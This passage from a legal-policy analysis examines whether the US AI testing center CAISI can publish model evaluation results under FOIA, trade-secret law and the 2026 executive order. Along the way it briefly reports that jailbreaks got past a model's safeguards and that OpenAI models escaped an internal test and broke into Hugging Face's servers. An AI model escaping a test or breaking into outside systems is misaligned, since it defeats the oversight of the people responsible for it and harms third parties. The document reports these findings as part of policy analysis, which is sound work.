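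CAISI could reply that checking a finished model for dangerous abilities is evaluation for the government's own purposes. That seems right for a routine pre-release test, though some of the work on new testing methods might count as joint research. The developer would also have trouble protecting CAISI's scores, because subparagraph (B) leaves that protection to the director's choice, and a memorandum that never mentions the CRADA statute is poor evidence that the director chose it. The developer's argument is stronger for its own documents, because the ban in subparagraph (A) applies without any decision by the director. Exemption 4 would usually exempt those documents anyway.

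### If CAISI broke its promise

A developer could bring a contract claim for damages against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. It would have to prove that both sides intended to be bound, that each gave something of value, and that the official who signed had actual authority to commit the government. The Federal Circuit held in Trauma Service Group v. United States (1997) that any agreement meeting these conditions can be a contract, so calling the document a memorandum would not defeat the claim. The claim would almost certainly fail, however, if the document included a statement that the parties did not intend to create legal obligations.

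If Jackson's description is accurate, the original memoranda gave OpenAI and Anthropic at most an assurance of confidentiality and no right to damages. That assurance could still have helped CAISI withhold the companies' documents from a requester.

In Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had broken a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) by disclosing a company's proprietary information. If an agency published an AI developer's training method on its website, the developer would have a similar complaint and could argue that competitors now knew how to copy the method.

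Damages for publishing a score would be harder to prove. The developer would have to show with reasonable certainty how much money it lost because of the publication. Customers might instead have left because a rival released a better model that week, or because outside testers found the same weakness. The developer also could not easily recover for a release that FOIA required, since officials have no authority to promise to disobey a statute.

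The developer could withhold its next model without going to court. It could also keep cooperating but offer less, for example by supplying only the version with full safeguards or refusing to explain how it trained the model. The other four developers would notice how CAISI had treated a partner and might do the same. Losing this cooperation would probably be more serious for CAISI than an award of damages.

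Leaving would also have drawbacks for the developer. Customers and officials might wonder what it wanted to hide, and a company that avoids CAISI may still have to deal with the White House over its release plans. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News, so at least one developer values the center enough to lobby for it. CAISI may therefore have more room to negotiate over publication than its lack of legal power suggests, especially if it asks every developer for the same terms.

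### Face recognition vendors accept publication

NIST has long run another voluntary testing program, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, in which developers must agree to publication to take part. Developers sign a participation agreement and send NIST compiled software. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developers have not seen, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

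The published results are sometimes embarrassing for developers. In December 2019, NIST reported how the accuracy of 189 algorithms from 99 developers varied with a person's race, sex and age. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others, and readers could look up each algorithm by developer. Companies have kept submitting software since, which suggests that named results don't always drive volunteers away.

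This arrangement also avoids most of the legal problems CAISI might face. A vendor that knows in advance that NIST will publish its error rates cannot easily claim they are confidential under Exemption 4 or the Trade Secrets Act. It has also agreed to publication, so it has no promise of secrecy to enforce. NIST receives software it can run but no explanation of how the developer trained it, so its reports can describe performance in detail without revealing the training method.

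CAISI could copy these terms only in part. A good rank in NIST's evaluation helps a face recognition company win customers, many of them governments. The makers of leading AI models gain less from a government score because they can already advertise their results on many public benchmarks. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could also be dangerous, whereas a face recognition error rate is of little use to a criminal. And companies that dislike NIST's terms can decline to take part. Amazon sold a well-known face recognition service in 2019 but was not among the 99 developers.

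These differences seem to justify delay and redaction more than complete secrecy. CAISI could, for instance, test a model only if the developer agrees that CAISI will publish the main scores once the model is on sale and keep transcripts and training details private. The developer would know the terms before it handed anything over. However, a developer with a dangerous model might refuse those terms, and that is the model CAISI most needs to test.

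### Publication practice at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it has published findings about American models. In February 2024, it said it planned to publish a selection of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. That May it released results for five language models under color code names, so readers could not tell who had made them. By the end of the year it was naming models in its joint reports with CAISI.

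The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past the model's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic has continued to work with both institutes. Voluntary access evidently does not prevent a government institute from publishing an unflattering finding about a named model. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer objected, because there is no public sign that Anthropic did.

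The public does not know how much say developers have over UK AISI's reports. The institute has not published terms that give them a right to comment, a deadline for doing so or a veto. Its decision to leave its biology findings out of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report could reflect a developer's wishes, a concern about public safety or both.

The US Trade Secrets Act does not bind UK AISI's staff, although a developer could sue over a breach of confidence. Section 43 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets officials withhold information that is likely to damage commercial interests only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act requires no such balancing. Section 41 of the British act exempts information given in confidence, but only if the authority obtained it from someone else, so a British tester's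 own score would probably fall outside it, for much the same reason that an American tester's score would probably fall outside Exemption 4.

Access to American models can also end for reasons unrelated to what UK AISI publishes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, and that it reversed the request by October 2026. Generous confidentiality terms would not have protected the institute from such a request, because the US government was not a party to the arrangements.

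## What has been published and withheld since 2024

The access agreements are secret, but the numbers of evaluations CAISI has completed and reports it has published are public. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports on named models. That leaves roughly 35 evaluations without a public report, depending on how NIST counts a report that covers several models. CAISI published two more reports in July.

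| Report published | Model | Developer | Announced access agreement | Status when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Yes | Unreleased |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Yes | Unreleased |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | No | Public |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | No | Public |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | No | Public |
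| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | No | Public |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | No | Public |

The first two reports, written with UK AISI, found that known jailbreaks usually got past Claude's safeguards and that o1 solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges. Each came out after its model's release. Every later report in the table is about a Chinese model.

These later reports mostly measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The 2025 report on DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI (2025) called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the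 frontier.

GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

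### Whether confidentiality promises explain the pattern

CAISI may publish named results mainly when it has not promised anyone confidentiality, and the record since 2025 seems to fit this hypothesis. None of the three Chinese companies has an announced agreement with CAISI. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it received nothing from Z.ai in confidence and had no future access to lose.

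The 2024 reports are an exception because both developers had signed agreements. But the reports date from an earlier administration, and the parties have since renegotiated those agreements.

The GLM-5.2 report is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. An appendix names three American models and gives their scores for comparison. On ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Anthropic and OpenAI both have agreements with CAISI.

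CAISI measured these scores with the models' system-level safeguards turned off. Anthropic had initially given Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organizations. CAISI therefore published named results for configurations that ordinary users could not test. Either the agreements allow publication, or the companies consented, or nobody thought the scores were confidential.

A developer would have had little reason to object, though, because the table shows American models well ahead of a Chinese rival at hacking, and the same report found that they answered fewer sensitive biology questions. The report doesn't show how CAISI would handle a result that embarrassed Anthropic or OpenAI. The Kimi K3 report, published six days later, refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

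The lack of a confidentiality promise does not seem to be enough to make CAISI publish a report on a company's models. The government announced no agreement with Google or xAI until May 2026, and both companies were selling models to the public well before then, but NIST's list of CAISI publications contains no report devoted to Gemini or Grok.

The reports that do exist are better explained by a White House request. America's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and NIST said the September 2025 DeepSeek report responded to that instruction. These reports are also easier to produce, because open weights are free to download, and the findings support the administration's case that American AI is ahead.

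The Action Plan doesn't explain why the pre-release findings on American models are missing. Confidentiality promises, CAISI's fear of losing access, or the security concerns that officials raised in 2026 might explain it. The Chinese companies differ from the American ones in all three respects, so the published record can't show which of them mattered. Britain's institute, which also depends on voluntary access, has continued to name American models. Its July 2026 analysis compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (UK AISI, 2026).

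### Executive Order 14409

President Trump made the security concerns formal policy on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order set up a system for examining models before release and gave security agencies the central role.

The order told officials to create a classified benchmarking process within 60 days, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Officials use the process to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in a letter that the job went to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA director also decides when to share assessments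 with developers and researchers.

The order also called for the voluntary framework that the White House finished in August. Under it, a developer asks the government whether its model is covered and, if so, gives the government up to 30 days' access before anyone else. Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can then use the model before its wider release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, as Mondaq noted, though staying out could bring national security scrutiny and harm a company's reputation.

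In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances assess the standard, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The scores would remain classified, but the public would know who qualifies for early access and why.

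Classified benchmarks make publication harder even when a score seems harmless. If officials announced that Mythos Preview was a covered model and GPT-5.5 was not, readers could compare the two models' public ExploitBench scores and make a reasonable guess at the secret threshold. Results from public benchmarks carry less of this risk, so CAISI's choice of test partly determines what it can publish later.

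### The June pause

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

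Business secrecy does not appear in this account. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Some officials also thought the order directed a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, so a dispute over who controls testing may have contributed to the pause.

Some publication continued. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed on July 23. NIST has since posted guidance on testing methods and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. However, ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That report is consistent with these publications if the pause applies mainly to American models, but the government has not explained what the pause covers.

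The security rationale is plausible for attack transcripts and for a precise account of a model's weaknesses, from which a foreign government could learn which safeguards to attack. It is a much less convincing reason to withhold every score. CAISI itself published the hacking scores of Mythos Preview, one of the models behind the reported concern, about five weeks after the pause began.

### Questions from Congress

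Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also supported a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with CAISI. The GLM-5.2 report appeared three weeks later, though nothing public connects it to the letter.

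Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained about missing findings on Chinese models in an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He pointed out that under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish evaluations of these models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. According to press reports, CAISI had stopped including such findings. The GLM-5.2 report has chapters on general capabilities, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but none on censorship.

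In a letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why the government had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

Neither kind of secrecy easily explains the missing censorship findings. CAISI had announced no agreement with Z.ai or Moonshot, and anyone can ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square. CAISI may have had other priorities or too few staff.

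### Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director

The main court case about the new system concerns its rules, not its test results. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is supposed to set requirements for confidentiality, nondisclosure and the protection of intellectual property. Its text could show what the government now promises developers. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but The Next Web reported in August that the framework itself was not. A White House official acknowledged this but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

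On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent its FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group first asked for the complete text of the framework. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It did not send a request to CAISI or ask for any model's scores.

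Part of the request was about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July for companies and agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Like the framework, it came from Executive Order 14409. The White House had described it only in a short press release.

Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others if the requester shows an urgent need to inform the public. The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed the next day. The Treasury and the export bureau missed FOIA's ten-day deadline for deciding on expedited processing. The science office said the request had to be sent by a different route, so the group resubmitted it on August 25.

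Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., on September 1. It asked the judge to order them to produce, by September 30, every non-exempt record and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. It also sought a preliminary injunction, an order to prevent harm while a case is pending.

The complaint argued that the records would soon be outdated, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and the government applies the undisclosed rules to each one. It also described how the Commerce Department had used an export-control power in June to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two new models within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

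Protect Democracy contrasted this secrecy with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI allowed these outsiders to publish a detailed account of its failure even though its own secrets were at stake.

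On September 15, the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. Bot Mutiny reports that on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, saying it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

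| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index listed no record containing GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. On the legal authority for the two programs, the government cited only the draft order, which includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

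### How strong the claims are

Exemption 5 is a good basis for withholding the draft order, which records legal advice and was written by officials nine days before the president signed the final version. It is a weaker basis for withholding the framework, which was finished and which officials had discussed with the companies it was meant for. Courts generally do not let an agency use the protection for deliberations to hide rules it is already applying. The government also invoked the separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents, but it would have to show that the framework qualifies.

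Exemption 1 covers only information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what the White House official had acknowledged in August. Officials may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, allows them to classify a document even after a FOIA request arrives, if a senior official personally takes part and the information is not already public. The official may also have been imprecise or mistaken in August. Judges usually defer to an agency's sworn explanation of a security risk, so Protect Democracy may struggle to win on this point even if the timing looks suspicious.

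The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. The act encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as a description of a newly found software flaw or a method of blocking an attack. In return, it gives them protections, including an exemption from FOIA (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026).

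Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it for short periods. It lapsed from September 30 to November 12, 2025, and again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A February 3 funding law then extended it to September 30, 2026. Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) reported on September 8 that the House had approved a further extension to December 11. President Trump was expected to sign the bill soon, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). If he did, the act was in force when the government sent its October letter.

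The answer probably doesn't matter for these records. All 30 date from between May 24 and September 17, when the act was certainly in force, and its expiry clause preserves protection for information the government obtained under it before a lapse.

The government would have a harder time showing that the act covers the records at all. A list of companies allowed to use a model early does not describe a threat or a defense. The framework appears to be a set of rules that officials wrote, not information that a company shared. Parts of either document might qualify, for example if a message to a lab mentioned a particular vulnerability. The government would then have to explain why it could not black out those parts and release the rest.

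The government's claim to business secrecy is strongest for the partner lists, but even there it cited Exemption 4 as only one of three grounds for withholding. Protect Democracy would have to overcome all three to obtain any of the names.

### What would remain without business secrecy

For each of the 30 records, the government cited at least one other exemption besides Exemption 4. If those other claims are valid, it could still withhold all 30 records even if a court rejected every Exemption 4 claim in the case, or Congress decided that business secrecy no longer applied to the new testing system.

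Classification applies independently of trade secret law because it protects a different interest and different people control it. A developer can consent to publishing its own business secrets, but only an authorized official can declassify a government document. A CAISI scientist who published a classified score with the developer's approval would not violate the Trade Secrets Act, but could still lose a security clearance and be prosecuted under the laws on national defense information.

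Exemption 4 probably does not cover scores and official judgements that CAISI produced, because no company supplied them. But they are among the easiest information for the government to classify, because the general order on classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

The classification order lets officials classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and it bars them from classifying information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. These rules would make it hard to classify a finding that a model gives users bad medical advice, but easy to classify a finding that it can break into a power company's network.

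The 2015 act could restrict publication of some unclassified test material. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software and the model's developer reported it to the government under the act, the report would be exempt from FOIA. The act would be much less likely to cover CAISI's overall score for the same model, because a percentage does not show how to attack or defend a system.

A developer can still publish tests it ran itself, as long as it reveals no classified government information. OpenAI could publish its account of the Hugging Face incident without asking CAISI, but it would need the government's permission to publish its model's score on the classified benchmark.

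## What an official could publish today, and how a developer could object

An invented case shows how the rules on business secrecy work together when nothing is classified. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer called Alder gives CAISI access to a model that it plans to release on March 31. CAISI finishes its report on Friday, March 12. It then holds five items:

- a note from Alder on the model's architecture (its internal design) and training
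- transcripts in which the model breaks into a simulated company network
- a score of 64 out of 100 on a set of hacking challenges
- an internal judgement that the model has passed CAISI's danger threshold for cyberattacks
- a draft public statement: "Alder's next model can carry out serious cyberattacks without expert help."

The access agreement is an ordinary memorandum, not a CRADA. No real agreement is public, so the confidentiality clause here is a guess based on common business contracts. Under it, CAISI promises to keep confidential anything nonpublic that it receives from Alder or learns by testing the model, unless Alder consents to disclosure or the law requires it.

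| Item | Exemption 4 | Trade Secrets Act | Confidentiality clause | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training note | Exempt | Forbids publication without separate legal authority | Forbids publication | High |
| Attack transcripts | Exempt where they reveal how Alder built the model | Forbids publishing those passages; unclear for the rest | Forbids publication | Low |
| Score | Probably not exempt | Probably allows release on request; unclear without one | Forbids publication, but not a release that FOIA requires | Fairly high with a request, low without |
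| Internal judgement | Probably not exempt, though Exemption 5 may apply | Probably does not cover it | Same as for the score | Moderate |
| Draft statement | Finding probably not exempt; Alder's name and plans may be; Exemption 5 probably covers the draft | May forbid revealing an unannounced model | Forbids publication | Moderate for the finding, low for the name |

On March 12, CAISI's director could not safely publish any of the five items on the center's own initiative. A criminal statute prohibits publishing the training note. The main obstacle to publishing the judgement is the promise to Alder. If the memorandum is not legally binding, breaking that promise would mostly risk CAISI's access to Alder's next model.

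Someone who filed a FOIA request would probably get the score. They would probably get the judgement too once CAISI had adopted it as its final position, because CAISI could then no longer withhold it as advice.

### Naming the developer

The draft statement combines a government finding with two facts that came from Alder: its name and the existence of a new model. Courts have sometimes protected such facts. In a 2015 case that the Department of Justice cites, a judge in Washington, D.C., held that the identities of companies in a pilot security program were information obtained from those companies, even where the names appeared only in emails between officials. In a 2021 case about oil refineries that had asked to be excused from a federal requirement, another Washington judge treated the fact that a refinery had applied as its own commercial information, "if not the result of that petition".

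By the same reasoning, the fact that Alder submitted an unannounced model might be Alder's information, but CAISI's finding would not be. CAISI would still have to show that the name was commercial in itself, as the D.C. Circuit required in CREW v. DOJ. That would be difficult if Alder had already announced both the model and its work with CAISI. Alder also could not object merely because publication would embarrass it. In 2013 a Washington judge accepted that revealing a closed investigation could hurt a company's reputation, but held that this did not make the information commercial.

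### Publishing the score without a request

Alder's best argument against publishing the score without a request is that the Trade Secrets Act may cover information that Exemption 4 does not. Two appeals courts have suggested otherwise. The Seventh Circuit wrote in 1984 that a record outside Exemption 4 is "even more clearly" outside the Act, and the Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in a 2022 footnote. A 1976 House report reached the same practical result for a different reason, saying that disclosure of material outside the exemption would be "authorized by law".

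If those statements apply to the score, CAISI could publish it without waiting for a request. But both courts were considering reports that companies had written and someone had requested. Neither had to decide whether the Act covers a government measurement, which may fall outside Exemption 4 only because no company supplied it. So a cautious CAISI lawyer would still want Alder's consent.

### Changing one fact at a time

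If CAISI had no confidentiality agreement with Alder and had promised nothing, it still could not publish the training note, because the Trade Secrets Act does not depend on a promise. Exemption 4 would probably still cover the note, since judges in Washington treat the lack of an assurance as only one factor. The score and the judgement would be much easier to publish, because CAISI could rely on NIST's power to publish technical data and would have no promise to break. Alder could still sue, arguing that the Act covers the score.

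Alder could consent to CAISI publishing the score and the statement but not the transcripts or the note. In a 2002 case about the plans for an antique aircraft, the Tenth Circuit said that documents are no longer secret for the purposes of Exemption 4's trade secret protection once their owner lets the government release them to the public. But the owner had later withdrawn permission, and the plans stayed protected because the requester had not challenged the withdrawal. CAISI should therefore get written consent to an exact text and settle whether Alder can withdraw that consent. Alder cannot consent on behalf of a supplier whose secrets appear in the training note.

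Once the model is released on April 1, its name and existence are public, and outsiders can test it. Under Judge Croake's reasoning in the hearing aid case, that strengthens CAISI's case for publishing the score, though less so if CAISI tested a version with reduced safeguards. The training note is still secret. The promise to Alder also remains in force unless the clause expires on release, so the release may matter less than it seems to.

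**Finding already published.** If Alder publishes CAISI's score of 64 in its safety report, CAISI can repeat the figure because it is no longer private. But if Alder publishes only a score of 50 from its own test, CAISI's 64 is a different finding, and Alder's report doesn't change whether CAISI can publish it. This is also the case where the public would learn the most from CAISI's score and Alder would have the most reason to object.

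### Notice and written objections

Executive Order 12600, issued by President Reagan in 1987, requires agencies to notify the supplier of confidential commercial information when they may have to release it under FOIA, and to consider the supplier's objections (Reagan Library, 1987). FOIA itself does not require this notice. By its terms, the order creates no right that a company can enforce in court.

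A developer is better off relying on the Commerce Department's rule, *Confidential commercial information*, 15 C.F.R. § 4.9, because courts generally make agencies follow their published regulations. Under that rule, Alder should mark the passages it considers exempt when it submits them or soon afterwards. The marks expire after ten years unless Alder justifies a longer period.

If a journalist requests the test file, CAISI must notify Alder in writing about any passage Alder marked in good faith or CAISI itself thinks may be exempt. CAISI can skip the notice if it has already decided to withhold the passage. Alder then has seven working days after receiving the notice to object, or ten if the FOIA officer grants an extension. Alder must identify each passage and explain why it qualifies for Exemption 4. If Alder misses the deadline, CAISI will assume it has no objection.

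If CAISI rejects the objections, it must send Alder a second notice that gives its reasons, describes what it will release and sets a release date seven working days after Alder receives the notice, or ten with an extension.

Castellano's 2022 guide for companies, *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act*, recommends sending the agency two copies of the records. One highlights what the company wants withheld, and the other is already redacted so that officials can release it at once. The company should also be careful what it writes in its objection, because a requester can ask for that too.

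Here is the quickest realistic timetable if a journalist's request reaches CAISI on Monday, March 15. It assumes CAISI contacts Alder within two days and decides on the objections within one working day, although the Commerce rule sets no deadline for that decision.

| Step | Ordinary limits | Both extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Alder receives the first notice | Wednesday, March 17 | Wednesday, March 17 |
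| Objections are due | Friday, March 26 | Wednesday, March 31 |
| Alder receives notice of intended release | Monday, March 29 | Thursday, April 1 |
| CAISI can release the disputed passages | Wednesday, April 7 | Thursday, April 15 |

Even with the shorter limits, the disputed passages come out a week after the model. The two waiting periods total 14 working days, or 20 with extensions. That is about three or four weeks, most of the 30 days of early access that the White House framework allows. CAISI would also need part of that time to run the test and write its report.

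In practice, requests usually take much longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published in September 2026, reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025. Simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. At that pace, the journalist asking about Alder's model would wait until at least September. FOIA is therefore of little use for warning the public before a release.

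The notice procedure has two gaps that matter to Alder. It covers only information that the department obtained from an outside supplier, so CAISI could decide that the score was its own and release it without notice. It also applies only when somebody has made a FOIA request or appealed a refusal, so neither the order nor the Commerce rule would entitle Alder to notice if CAISI posted the report on its own initiative. A developer that wants notice in that case has to get it written into the access agreement.

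### Suing to stop a release

If CAISI rejects Alder's objections, Alder can bring a reverse-FOIA suit. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) uses that term for suits over records requested under FOIA. If CAISI planned to publish results that nobody had requested, Alder could probably still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, provided it found out in time.

Alder would first ask for a preliminary injunction to keep the material private while the case continued. It would have to show that it was likely to win and to suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge would also consider the harm to others and the public interest. Irreparable harm is easy to show for a training method, since a court cannot make a published method secret again. It is harder to show for a score, particularly once customers can try the model themselves.

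A judge reviews CAISI's decision more closely when it withholds a record than when it releases one. As Castellano explains, if a requester sues over a withheld record, CAISI has to justify withholding it and the judge considers the question afresh. If Alder sues over a decision to release a record, Alder has the burden of proof and the judge defers to CAISI. So Alder's best strategy is to persuade CAISI to withhold the record, then join the case on CAISI's side if the requester sues.

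The D.C. Circuit's decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2004) illustrates the limits of this deference. In June 1998 the Air Force gave McDonnell Douglas a contract to maintain KC-10 and KDC-10 aircraft, and a month later Lockheed asked for a copy. McDonnell Douglas sent the Air Force 11 submissions over two years, arguing that three kinds of price in the contract were exempt from disclosure. In June 2000 the Air Force decided to release all three, and the company sued.

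McDonnell Douglas objected to the release of its prices for eight optional years of work after the first, arguing that rivals could use them to undercut it if the Air Force reopened the contract to bids. The Air Force's lawyers told the court that this was unlikely to happen, but the court refused to consider that point because the Air Force had not given it as a reason when it decided to release the prices. The court also rejected an argument that rivals' lower prices would do little harm because price was only one of six factors in choosing a contractor. It held that the optional-year prices were exempt from disclosure and that releasing them would be unlawful.

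McDonnell Douglas also won on prices that consisted mostly of its suppliers' charges. It feared that Lockheed had received similar quotes from the same suppliers and could work out McDonnell Douglas's markup. The Air Force answered that it was "not uncommon" for suppliers to quote different prices to different contractors. The judges said they would defer to an agency's prediction, but not to a factual claim it could have checked but had not supported with evidence.

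The company lost on its hourly labor rates. It argued that rivals could calculate its markup because newspapers had reported what its mechanics earned, but the articles dated from 1996, two years before the company opened its center at the site, and gave average pay for the workers who were there before. The court did not consider another argument about these rates because the company had not raised it with the Air Force in time.

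Judge Garland dissented on the first two kinds of price. On the suppliers' charges, he pointed out that the company, which had the burden of proof, had only assumed that its rivals received the same quotes, while the Air Force had long experience of such contracts. He also saw a strong public interest in knowing what the government paid. The majority replied that the details revealed how the contractor operated, not how the government did. That reply would be less convincing for a CAISI judgement, which records the government's own conclusion.

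The court applied the competitive-harm test, which the Supreme Court later abolished in Argus Leader, so a judge might now analyze the prices differently. But the rules about reasons and evidence still apply. After the ruling, the Justice Department's FOIA Post bulletin *Treatment of Unit Prices After McDonnell Douglas v. Air Force* advised agencies to follow the notice process and create a detailed record to support each release. CAISI's letter to Alder should therefore explain why the score is government information and why a competitor could not use it to recover Alder's secrets. Alder has to include all its arguments and evidence in its objections, which may be due within seven working days.

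In a later case that is closer to AI testing, the Defense Department planned to release its evaluations of quality control at two aerospace manufacturers, Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit agreed with the companies that the department had not properly applied Exemption 4, and sent the matter back. An agency can therefore lose a reverse-FOIA case over its own evaluations if its reasoning is poor.

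A company can also benefit from delay. The D.C. Circuit decided the McDonnell Douglas case in July 2004, six years after Lockheed's request. If publication of Alder's score were delayed that long from March 2027, hardly anyone would still care about it. Courthouse News describes a similar dispute, in which a losing bidder asked in 2003 for a copy of an Air Force contract to repair jet engines. A trial judge barred the Air Force from releasing the itemized prices, though not the hourly labor rates, and the appeals court did not rule until 2008.

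### Saying less, or telling someone else

CAISI could make a finding useful without publishing its report, for example by leaving out the developer's name, as UK AISI did in 2024 by using color codes. This protects a secret only if readers cannot work out which developer is meant. If CAISI announced on March 12 that "a model due for release this month" had passed its threshold, and only Alder was about to release one, readers could identify Alder. An annual total would be safer, such as a statement that three of the twelve models CAISI tested in 2027 had passed the threshold. Alder's clause might still forbid publishing a total, because it covers everything CAISI learns from testing, so the parties would do well to allow totals in the agreement.

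Alder could also publish the finding in the safety report that accompanies its model, since the Trade Secrets Act does not stop Alder from revealing its own secrets. CAISI could offer a paragraph for the report and repeat it publicly once Alder had published it. This is probably the easiest lawful way to get a named result to the public by March 31. But Alder would decide whether to include the paragraph and could put it next to a more flattering interpretation.

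Congress can get much more than a journalist can. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so Exemption 4 would not justify refusing a committee. Under the reasoning of the Justice Department's 1981 opinion, the Trade Secrets Act would not prevent disclosure either, so CAISI could give a committee with jurisdiction all five items, including the training note. The executive branch has generally not treated a letter from one member, such as Senator Budd's in June 2026, as a request from Congress.

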